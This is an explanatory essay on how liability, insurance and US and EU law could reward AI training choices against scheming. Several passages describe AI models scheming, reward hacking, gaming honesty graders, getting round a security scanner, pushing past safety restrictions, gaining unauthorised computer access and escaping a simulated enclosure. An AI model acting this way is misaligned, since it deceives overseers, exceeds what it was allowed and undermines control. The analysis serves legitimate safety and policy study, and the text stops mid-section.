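# Liability, insurance and AI training choices that reduce rare catastrophic failures

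## What the training choices are and how money could reward them

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm to other people. Insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to make those payments in return for a regular fee, called a premium. Both can make people more careful, since whoever pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Some legal scholars now want to apply both to the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude).

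The hardest case for that proposal is a catastrophe in which a model has deceived the people responsible for it. Developers can train models in ways that may make such deception less likely, but doing so has a capability cost, which is whatever the developer loses through weaker performance, delays, computing expense or fewer sales. Damages or premiums will change how a company trains its models only if they outweigh that cost.

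### Scheming

An AI system is scheming if it pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from the people who train and test it. A scheming model would have reason to behave well in tests, because a developer who saw its aims would retrain it or refuse to release it. It would act on those aims when it expected to get away with it. That might happen only once, after it had gained access to many other computers. Until then, its record could look exactly like an honest model's.

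No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and the best-described incidents of 2026 fall short of scheming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that got round an automated security scanner. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both stated openly that it was doing so, whereas a scheming model would have concealed it. Even so, OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

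Anthropic had a similar experience after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment (a gap between what developers intend and what a model does). If audits miss reckless models, they will presumably be even less likely to catch one that deliberately hides its misalignment.

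### Four training choices

The choices below all concern reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. The developer gives the model a task in a prepared setting, called an environment. A grader, often another AI model, scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The weakness of this method is that the model learns to cheat if cheating earns a high score, which developers call reward hacking.

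**Keeping written reasoning out of the reward.** Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A grader that reads it could give credit for a sound method and mark down a plan to cheat, so a developer has some reason to allow this. But a model that loses marks for writing down a plan to cheat may stop writing it down and go on cheating. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it works hard to avoid such training for this reason. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Human and automated monitors then keep a useful source of evidence. OpenAI noted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch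 than one that leaves it out.

Following the rule takes some engineering. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought, traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. It gives no figure for any performance lost by leaving the reasoning out of the reward, so it is only a guess that the loss might be small.

**Training directly against covert behaviour.** The developer rewards candour and penalises concealment. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations. It also said it was improving its reward models, the systems that produce the scores, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably.

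This method can backfire because the grader rewards what looks honest. During training, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. A worse result would be a model that learned to conceal things only where no grader could notice. A model might also behave honestly because it had recognised a test, so OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track how often this happens.

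Honesty training presumably uses extra computing and could make a model more hesitant, but OpenAI reports no measurement of either effect. The overheads its post does describe come from other measures. The phrase "great cost and delays" refers to securing the company's research systems, and the figure of roughly 20% is the computing used to run the monitors, relative to the computing they watch.

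**Removing or repairing tasks that reward cheating.** Some training environments contain a loophole, and some are impossible to complete without cheating. Anthropic thinks these defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. They then put the model into simulated situations, some of which drew on real incidents from the summer of 2026. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

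This experiment is fairly strong evidence that bad tasks can produce bad conduct well beyond those tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much a given fix would help, because defects were more concentrated in the experiment than they would be in a normal training run. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. The model in the experiment was pursuing high scores rather than a hidden long-term aim, so the link to scheming in the strict sense is still an inference.

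The costs are better documented here than for the other choices, at least in time:

- In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier saved version.
- In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them.
- During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to plain breakage, and reinstated them only after repair.

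Anthropic does not say how any of this affected the finished model's capabilities. Some of the work may even have paid for itself, because training on a broken task gives a model few skills that a customer would want.

**Limiting reinforcement learning on long autonomous tasks.** A model rewarded only after hours or days of work learns to persist past obstacles, including safety restrictions. OpenAI saw this in its long-running model, which often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. A more speculative worry is that long tasks encourage scheming. They give training more opportunity than short tasks do to favour plans with distant pay-offs, which could lead a model to develop a hidden long-term goal that makes patient deception worthwhile.

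A developer could respond by shortening the tasks, or by using fewer long ones. OpenAI instead paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. Then it restored limited access. A company would understandably rather keep the long tasks, since the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. Autonomous work of that length is among the things customers might pay most for, so limiting it could well be the most expensive of the four choices. OpenAI gives no estimate of what a limit would cost.

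The nearest evidence comes from pauses that developers ordered mainly for security, and it shows only what delay looks like. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training bypassed network restrictions. Anthropic later delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position but did not estimate the loss in money.

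### Fire insurance and sprinklers

Supporters of AI insurance usually take fire insurance as their model. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its policyholders, in a city of tightly packed wooden houses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and spreading fire-prevention practices. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison, although an insurer's incentive to prevent losses is ordinary economics.

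In an invented example, a warehouse among houses has a 1 in 100 chance each year of burning and doing $5 million of damage to the neighbours. The expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is $50,000 a year. Sprinklers costing $25,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 in 500 and the expected loss to $10,000 a year. If the law makes the owner pay for the neighbours' losses, the sprinklers save the owner an expected $40,000 a year for $25,000, so the owner installs them.

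Now suppose the owner's whole business is worth $1 million. The owner cannot lose more than that, so sprinklers lower its expected loss only from $10,000 to $2,000, and it does not install them. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof because it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

Insurance changes the owners' incentives again. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that pays at most $5 million (the policy limit) for a premium of $60,000, which covers the expected loss plus expenses and profit. If the premium is the same with or without sprinklers, even the rich owner no longer has a financial reason to install them, because the insurer will pay for the fire either way. This weakening of the incentive to take care is called moral hazard. But if the insurer sends an inspector and charges only $12,000 when the building has sprinklers,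 any insured owner, rich or poor, saves $48,000 on the premium by installing them. The poor owner would be unlikely to buy the policy, though, unless a lender or the law required it.

### When insurance reduces harm and when it adds to it

So the same product can make a warehouse safer or more dangerous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, turns this into a general test. It starts from an ideal world in which liability works perfectly and everyone takes precautions until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Real firms fall short of that for various reasons, including being judgment-proof. Insurance then lowers care further through moral hazard, and this danger grows with the policy limit. But the insurer can raise care again by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring conduct, requiring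 safety standards, refusing claims from customers who break the terms, and paying for safety research.

If these efforts more than make up for the moral hazard, harm is lower than under liability alone, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they only offset it, harm is unchanged, and if they fall short, harm rises and insurance has a net moral hazard effect. Insurance can improve on liability alone only where firms were taking too little care to begin with.

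*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that leading AI companies are in that position because they are racing for market share and each pays the full cost of safety research that also benefits its competitors. An insurer that covered several developers would capture more of the benefit, since research by one could reduce claims from the others. Trout works at AIUC but completed the underlying research before joining.

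Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose article prompted Trout's reply, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads firms to reduce risk. Trout himself gives an example from cyber insurance that supports their view. After an incident, some insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. This can reduce what the insurer pays without making another attack less likely.

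### The chain from a harm to a training decision

For damages or premiums to reward one of the four training choices, five things have to be true at once.

1. **Harm leads to a payment.** If a model causes a disaster and nobody can make its developer pay, the developer saves nothing by preventing it.
2. **The payment is large enough to matter.** The warehouse owner could compare a saving of $40,000 with a cost of $25,000. An AI developer would need the same two numbers, and the capability cost is missing for every choice described above.
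3. **Someone can estimate the risk.** That includes how far a particular training choice lowers it. Fire insurers can count past fires, but scheming may give no warning before the first serious loss.
4. **Someone can verify the training choice.** An inspector can look up and see sprinklers. Whether a grader read a model's reasoning is a fact buried in the developer's software, and Anthropic itself discovered only afterwards that some of its runs had broken its own rule.
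5. **The reward reaches the developer before it decides how to train.**

Trout points out that even premiums that ignore a firm's precautions would rise with the firm's size and the scale of its deployments. Such premiums could therefore slow a reckless industry down. But if a developer paid the same premium however it trained its models, the premium would give it no reason to repair a faulty training environment.

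The last condition, about timing, is easy to overlook because a building owner can install sprinklers in any year and collect the discount at the next renewal. But a developer makes many of its training decisions in the middle of a run, under pressure to finish. When Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in February, it had to choose between throwing away three days of work and carrying on. If an insurer had noticed the better choice a year later and cut the premium then, the discount could have influenced that decision only if Anthropic had been expecting it.

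## When the law would make a developer pay for a training choice

A developer has a financial reason to consider damages when making a training choice only if it believes a court could later connect a disaster to that choice. In the United States, whether a court could do so depends mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Each state has its own version, and few of the rules mention AI. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that they apply to AI anyway, unless a legislature passes a law to prevent it.

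An invented case helps compare the rules. A company sells a model that writes and maintains software with little supervision. During training, its engineers proposed replacing most of the long autonomous tasks with shorter ones, because they feared the long tasks were teaching the model to hide things. The change would have cost $200 million a year in lost sales, and managers rejected it. Later the model secretly plants code in a program that many hospitals use. The hospitals' systems fail, patients die, and the harm totals $20 billion. The patients never bought anything from the developer, so the disclaimers in its customer contracts do not bind them.

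Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred any business that developed, modified or used the AI from blaming the model as a defence, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. But the patients and their families still need a rule that makes the developer responsible.

### Negligence

Negligence makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on it. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

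B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose the long tasks gave the model a 3% chance each year of causing the hospital disaster, and shorter tasks would have made it 1%. The safer method would have prevented an expected loss of $400 million a year (2% of $20 billion) at a cost of $200 million, so rejecting it was negligent. If the chances were 0.3% and 0.1%, it would have prevented an expected loss of only $40 million a year, so rejecting it was reasonable. Nobody can tell which pair of probabilities is closer to the truth for a real model.

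Juries seldom see this algebra. A judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done. Jurors also know that the disaster happened, which may make it seem more likely than it did beforehand.

The developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen what the model would do. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think this is a serious problem for existing law, because an AI system's independence obscures the foreseeability and intent on which many legal rules depend. In the hospital case, the engineers' proposal would rebut much of this argument, because it shows that people inside the company had worried about concealment. It would also let the patients name a specific precaution the developer should have taken. They need one because a court is unlikely to accept that the developer should not have built the model at all.

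Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that let graders score its model's written reasoning would find that choice harder to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly committed to avoiding it. The developer in the hospital case would have an easier time defending its decision not to use shorter training tasks. OpenAI kept its long-running model after the trouble described earlier and added safeguards around it, so the developer could say it had done much the same as a leading competitor.

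That would help the developer but wouldn't guarantee that it won. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Radios, however, were cheap and obviously useful. Shorter training tasks may be very expensive, and their effect on scheming is unproven, so a court would need much more persuading to fault the whole AI industry for not using them.

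Lawyers have long struggled to say what standard of care applies to software developers, according to Hyperdimensional. One compromise the essay describes is for companies or a standards body to write down best practices, and for any developer that follows them to be effectively safe from liability. This would give developers a clear target, but it would also stop a court from ruling that an industry's usual precautions were inadequate, as Hand did in 1932. If the best practices left out an expensive training choice, negligence law would give developers no reason to adopt it.

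### Proving that the safer method would have prevented the harm

Even a careless developer pays only for harm that its carelessness caused. The patients would have to show that, more likely than not, shorter tasks would have prevented the disaster. They could show this on the figures above, because cutting the risk from 3% to 1% prevents two out of every three such disasters, so there is about a 67% chance that it would have prevented this one.

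Suppose instead that the developer had refused to repair faulty training tasks, and that the repairs would have cost $50 million a year and cut the risk of disaster from 3% to 2%. Any reasonable developer would have made them, because they would have prevented an expected loss of $200 million a year, four times their cost. But they would have prevented only one disaster in three, so the patients could not show that the repairs would more likely than not have prevented this one, and the developer would pay nothing.

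When the only evidence is statistical, a developer faces damages for rejecting a training choice only if that choice would have cut the risk by more than half. Some states soften this rule in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery, but a court would have to extend that idea to AI. Better evidence about the particular incident could also help the patients. If the company's records showed that the model had learned the harmful behavior in one faulty task, the patients would not need to rely on averages.

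Expert witnesses could try to supply the missing evidence by retraining the model with the rejected method and comparing the results. Anthropic's experiment with exploitable environments shows roughly what such evidence might look like, though it did not estimate the odds of any real disaster. A court would also need access to the developer's data, code and computers, and somebody would have to pay for the computing.

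Mukherjee and Chang propose a less demanding kind of proof. Courts would treat an AI system's observable features as evidence of the care its makers took, with its safety architecture serving as a proxy for the standard of care. They would also draw a graph of how developers, customers and AI systems contributed to the harm. This approach could help when a poorly safeguarded agent sets up other agents that do damage. It seems less suited to a scheming model, whose safeguards may have looked sound until it acted. In such cases, the training records are more likely to matter.

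### Product liability

A manufacturer must generally pay for harm caused by an item that left the factory with a fault, such as a cracked bottle, however careful the manufacturer was. For design defects, however, the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges, moved to a test that weighs risk against usefulness and resembles negligence, as Hyperdimensional explains. Under that test, the patients would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unsafe.

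A training method shapes everything the finished model does, so even though it is not a component like a fuel tank, the patients could describe the alternative design as the same model trained on shorter tasks. The internal proposal would show that the alternative existed and that the company's own engineers thought it workable.

The loss of performance would count against the patients, because usefulness is part of the test. If a model trained on shorter tasks could no longer do the long jobs customers wanted, the developer would say it was a different product. A car with a roof, for example, is not really an alternative design for a convertible. The patients would also have the same problem proving causation as in a negligence claim.

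The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Under a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, a victim who proves that a product's design caused the injury can win unless the manufacturer shows that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer would then have to justify the long tasks with its own figures. This could be a large advantage to a victim challenging a training choice, since only the developer is likely to have any figures.

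It is still unsettled whether a model counts as a product at all. Mukherjee and Chang note that the Restatement covers tangible property distributed commercially, which fits software badly. Some courts have looked past this when the complaint is about a design decision:

- In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap for negligent design over a "speed filter" that showed how fast a user was travelling, after a fatal car crash.
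- In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, including its lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Both rulings came before trial and decided only that the claims could go ahead. They also concerned features that anyone can see by opening the app. A claim about how a developer trained its model would require courts to go beyond these rulings.

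### Strict liability

Strict liability would let the patients skip most of this. Courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil, a law professor, gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A neighbour who does either must pay for the injuries it causes, even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil argues that developing frontier AI (the most capable models) belongs in the same class.

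The patients would still have to prove that the model caused the disaster and that the disaster was the kind of danger that justified the rule. But they would not have to prove what reasonable training is or what would have happened under another method, so the case would no longer depend on the engineers' proposal.

A court would first have to accept that the activity meets the usual test, which requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and an activity that is not in common use. Whether the activity is in common use depends largely on how the judge describes it, since only a few companies train frontier models but millions of people use them. The patients would also have difficulty with the first requirement, because the more convincingly they argue that a reasonable change in training would have made the model safe, the harder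 it is to show that the risk remains despite reasonable care.

If a court accepted the argument, the developer's incentives would change most for precautions that help only a little. For example, the repairs that cost $50 million cut the risk from 3% to 2%. Under negligence, making them saves the developer nothing, because the patients could not prove causation. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever the disaster happens, so the repairs save it an expected $200 million a year, provided that it could actually pay $20 billion (a large assumption that a later section examines). Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to limit or delay a dangerous deployment that no training method would make safe enough. The developer weighs the costs and risks itself, before the harm, with better information than a jury would have.

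In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says the central problem is that developers and their customers get most of the benefit from more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who had no say. Other scholars would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability deals with the central problem directly.

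Weil acknowledges several limits to liability. It does little to reward safety research that competitors can copy. A developer might move to a country with weaker rules, and courts could struggle to collect if it has few assets where the harm occurred. Liability also works badly for harms too large to compensate, unless smaller incidents come first and lead to lawsuits. Scheming may not cause smaller incidents first, so this gap is serious here.

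Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar, objects for a different reason. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette posted on a law blog, he argues that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect because it raises insurance costs. Suppose a faulty AI product injures someone whose health insurance already covers the $50,000 treatment. If the seller is strictly liable, its insurer must cover the same injury, and customers pay for this second layer of cover through higher prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make products safer, but he argues that the extra safety may be worth less than the extra insurance costs.

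This is a good argument against strict liability for every minor injury that an AI product causes. It is weaker in the hospital case, because the patients were not customers and would pay little of the developer's insurance bill, and the benefit of avoiding a $20 billion disaster could be large compared with the cost of duplicated cover. Geistfeld is also writing about sellers of commercial AI in general, which is a broader target than Weil's. A rule limited to frontier models and severe physical harm would duplicate much less cover, though somebody would have to set those limits.

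### Models that never leave the company

Developers use some of the most capable models only internally, at least for a time. These models can still hurt outsiders, as the Claude break-ins mentioned earlier show. If the model in the hospital case had escaped from an internal project before the company sold it, the patients would probably lose the product claim, because the Restatement covers only products that a company distributes commercially.

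Negligence would still apply. Mukherjee and Chang point out that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty of reasonable care, and running an untested model on a company network counts as conduct. Strict liability for dangerous activities does not depend on a sale either. If anything, the argument for it is easier to make here, since almost nobody runs unreleased frontier models and the public gets no immediate benefit from the risk. But the patients would have difficulty finding out what happened, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

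### What disclosure reveals, and what it discourages

During discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence in an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents, and its employees may have to answer questions under oath. In the hospital case, discovery could uncover the engineers' proposal, the training settings, the test results and the managers' reply. The reply might even include the loss of capability, which is missing from the public accounts of all four training choices. It could also help the patients argue that the company had been reckless, which matters for punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish or deter).

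Liability can't change a decision the company has already made, so it affects training only if managers expect it when they decide. A manager who imagines a jury reading the reply might accept the safer method, or might make the same decision as before but by telephone, to avoid leaving a written record.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence for the second reaction. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that companies kept many incidents quiet partly because they feared lawsuits. Because insurers' lawyers are cautious, as described earlier, the insurers' own claims records also do not always show which safeguards were in place. These examples concern attacks that have already happened, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the same fear would affect engineers' notes during training.

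When legal caution keeps companies from recording faults, the loss of knowledge could be greater for AI than for ordinary computer security. Anthropic published an account of the runs that had broken its rule about written reasoning. A company that followed very cautious legal advice might have fixed such a fault without recording it, and its own staff and everyone else would have learned less.

The law also gives developers reasons to keep records of safety concerns. A company that destroys documents when it expects a lawsuit risks court penalties, and a developer with no record of considering safety may look careless to a jury. California also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. These rules preserve existing records, but they cannot make engineers write down their doubts.

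### California and New York

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, deals with disclosure and leaves damages to tort law. According to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including one in which a model evades its developer's control.

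The law comes close to describing scheming. A developer must report, normally within 15 days, an incident in which a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer's framework must also cover risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that they get round oversight.

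Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer that promised shorter training tasks in its framework and then abandoned them to save $200 million a year could easily afford the penalty. It could also change the framework if it published its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties applies to failures such as not publishing, not reporting or not following the framework. Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as a limit on penalties for major incidents, but it doesn't limit a developer's total liability for a disaster. AGORA's text of the law expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the patients could still sue for the full $20 billion. They could probably also use the framework as evidence of what the developer had thought reasonable, which gives developers a reason to make only vague promises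 about training.

A second California law, SB 813, creates a system of independent auditors for AI. The system is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set the requirements for auditors.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave developers immunity from civil claims if an approved private body had certified the model. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), drops both. Under it, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. In the hospital case, an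 audit might help the developer look careful, but the patients could reply that the auditor never examined the decision about long tasks.

New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act, which state officials will begin to enforce in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, says that the Act's framework requirements are identical to California's, and they too cover internal use. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. An amendment in 2026 cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. Victims cannot sue under the Act itself, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

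### Bills that would change who pays

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from most claims of this kind. According to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms from a frontier model if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and met a further condition. PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

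In the hospital case, the bill would rule out a claim based on ordinary carelessness. The patients would have to show that managers knew of a serious danger and ignored it. Their case would depend almost entirely on the engineers' proposal and the managers' reply, so the developer would have even more reason to avoid putting such exchanges in writing. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports. Its liability provision covers harm to children, so it would not obviously help the hospital patients.

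Congress could override state law or add to it, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main attempts to override the states had come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

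Three federal proposals would affect the patients in different ways:

- **The AI LEAD Act**, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. That would settle the argument about whether software is a product, though not the harder one about whether another training method would have prevented the harm.
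- **The FRONTIER Act**, a House bill from July 2026, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that it preserves generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that one of its sponsors outlined a revision in November under which more protective state laws would survive.
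- **A Senate draft** would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on damages would depend on whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty, and on whether the override extended to tort claims.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it is unclear what they will do about AI. A developer planning a training run today therefore cannot be sure which rules will apply if the model causes harm in two years.

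### The European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. That would have helped the patients with their hardest problem. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so each country's law still governs fault-based claims.

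The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) remains in force. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The patients would not have to produce a reasonable alternative design, so the rejected training method would be useful evidence but not essential to the claim.

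The directive also makes proof easier. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. For a claim about how a company trained its model, this is a considerable improvement on American law, under which the party with the least information has most of the burden of proof.

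A developer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If a scheming model concealed its aims so well that no existing test could have found them, the developer has a plausible argument. The patients would answer that the danger of long training tasks was known, since the developer's own engineers had warned about it. A court would have to decide whether the defect was the hidden aim in this model or the known tendency of the method that produced it. Member states can restrict the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may vary between countries.

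Only individuals can claim under the directive, which limits its reach in a large disaster. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The patients could recover for their injuries, but the hospitals would have to rely on national law to recover the cost of rebuilding their systems. The directive probably would not cover a model that a developer uses only on its own computers in California either, because it applies only when a company supplies a product in the EU or puts it into use there.

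## What AI insurers cover and how they decide on price

A developer that expects to owe damages may try to insure against them. In the hospital case, it would want a policy that covers injuries to strangers, with a limit near $20 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*).

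At the end of 2026, a few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. AI companies also hold the ordinary business policies that any large firm buys. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, and many have obtained permission to exclude AI from them.

### The specialist policies

Most of the specialists are managing general agents, which design, price and sell policies while other insurers provide the money for claims. Much of that money comes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates each take a share of a risk. The table compares four products, drawing on the catalogue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and on *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

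| Product | Typical buyer | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | A company that promises its customers a certain accuracy from an AI tool | The tool performs worse than the agreed level | $50 million | Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic |
| Armilla | A company that sells or uses AI | Poor performance, false statements by a model (hallucinations), breaches of regulations | $25 million | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
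| Testudo | A medium or large company that uses generative AI | A legal claim over that use | No separate figure | Insurers at Lloyd's |
| AIUC | A company that sells AI agents | Harm from an agent's failure | $50 million | Insurers at Lloyd's |

CSIS puts the ceiling for the whole specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which presumably includes Testudo.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has sold a performance guarantee for AI tools, called aiSure, since 2018. It suits tools whose mistakes can be counted. Munich Re itself evaluated one customer's mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. The guarantee would be little use in the hospital case, because a scheming model could meet every accuracy target until it acted on its plan.

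The other three cover legal liability, which is closer to what a developer would need. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims made while the policy is in force. This matters for harm that takes years to appear. If a model hid its aims for three years and the insurer declined to renew after two, the developer could have no cover when the patients sued, even for harm done while it was paying premiums.

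AIUC, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Its policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors, though CSIS mentions no specific examination for Armilla or Testudo.

Most potential buyers of AI insurance rent a model from a developer under a contract that leaves them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. A retailer that paid OpenAI $100,000 in that period and lost $2 million through a model's mistake would have to cover the other $1.9 million itself or through insurance. The large developers do protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but the remaining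 risk makes those customers the natural market for AI insurance. Insurers also sell specialist policies to the large developers, partly because even a small policy reassures investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it.

Some products are narrower still. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB covers small businesses for physical harm and faulty advertising copy. Its examples include an AI-managed heating and cooling system that creates a slip hazard, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The Australian insurer QBE will cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules.

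### One application, from questionnaire to price

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes how insurers should assess an AI agent. Some of the steps are already common practice. AIUC's founders and staff led the work, so it is partly a plan for their own business, and they have also written much of the wider case for AI insurance. The other co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, QBE and the broker Aon, but only Trout endorses every claim in the paper.

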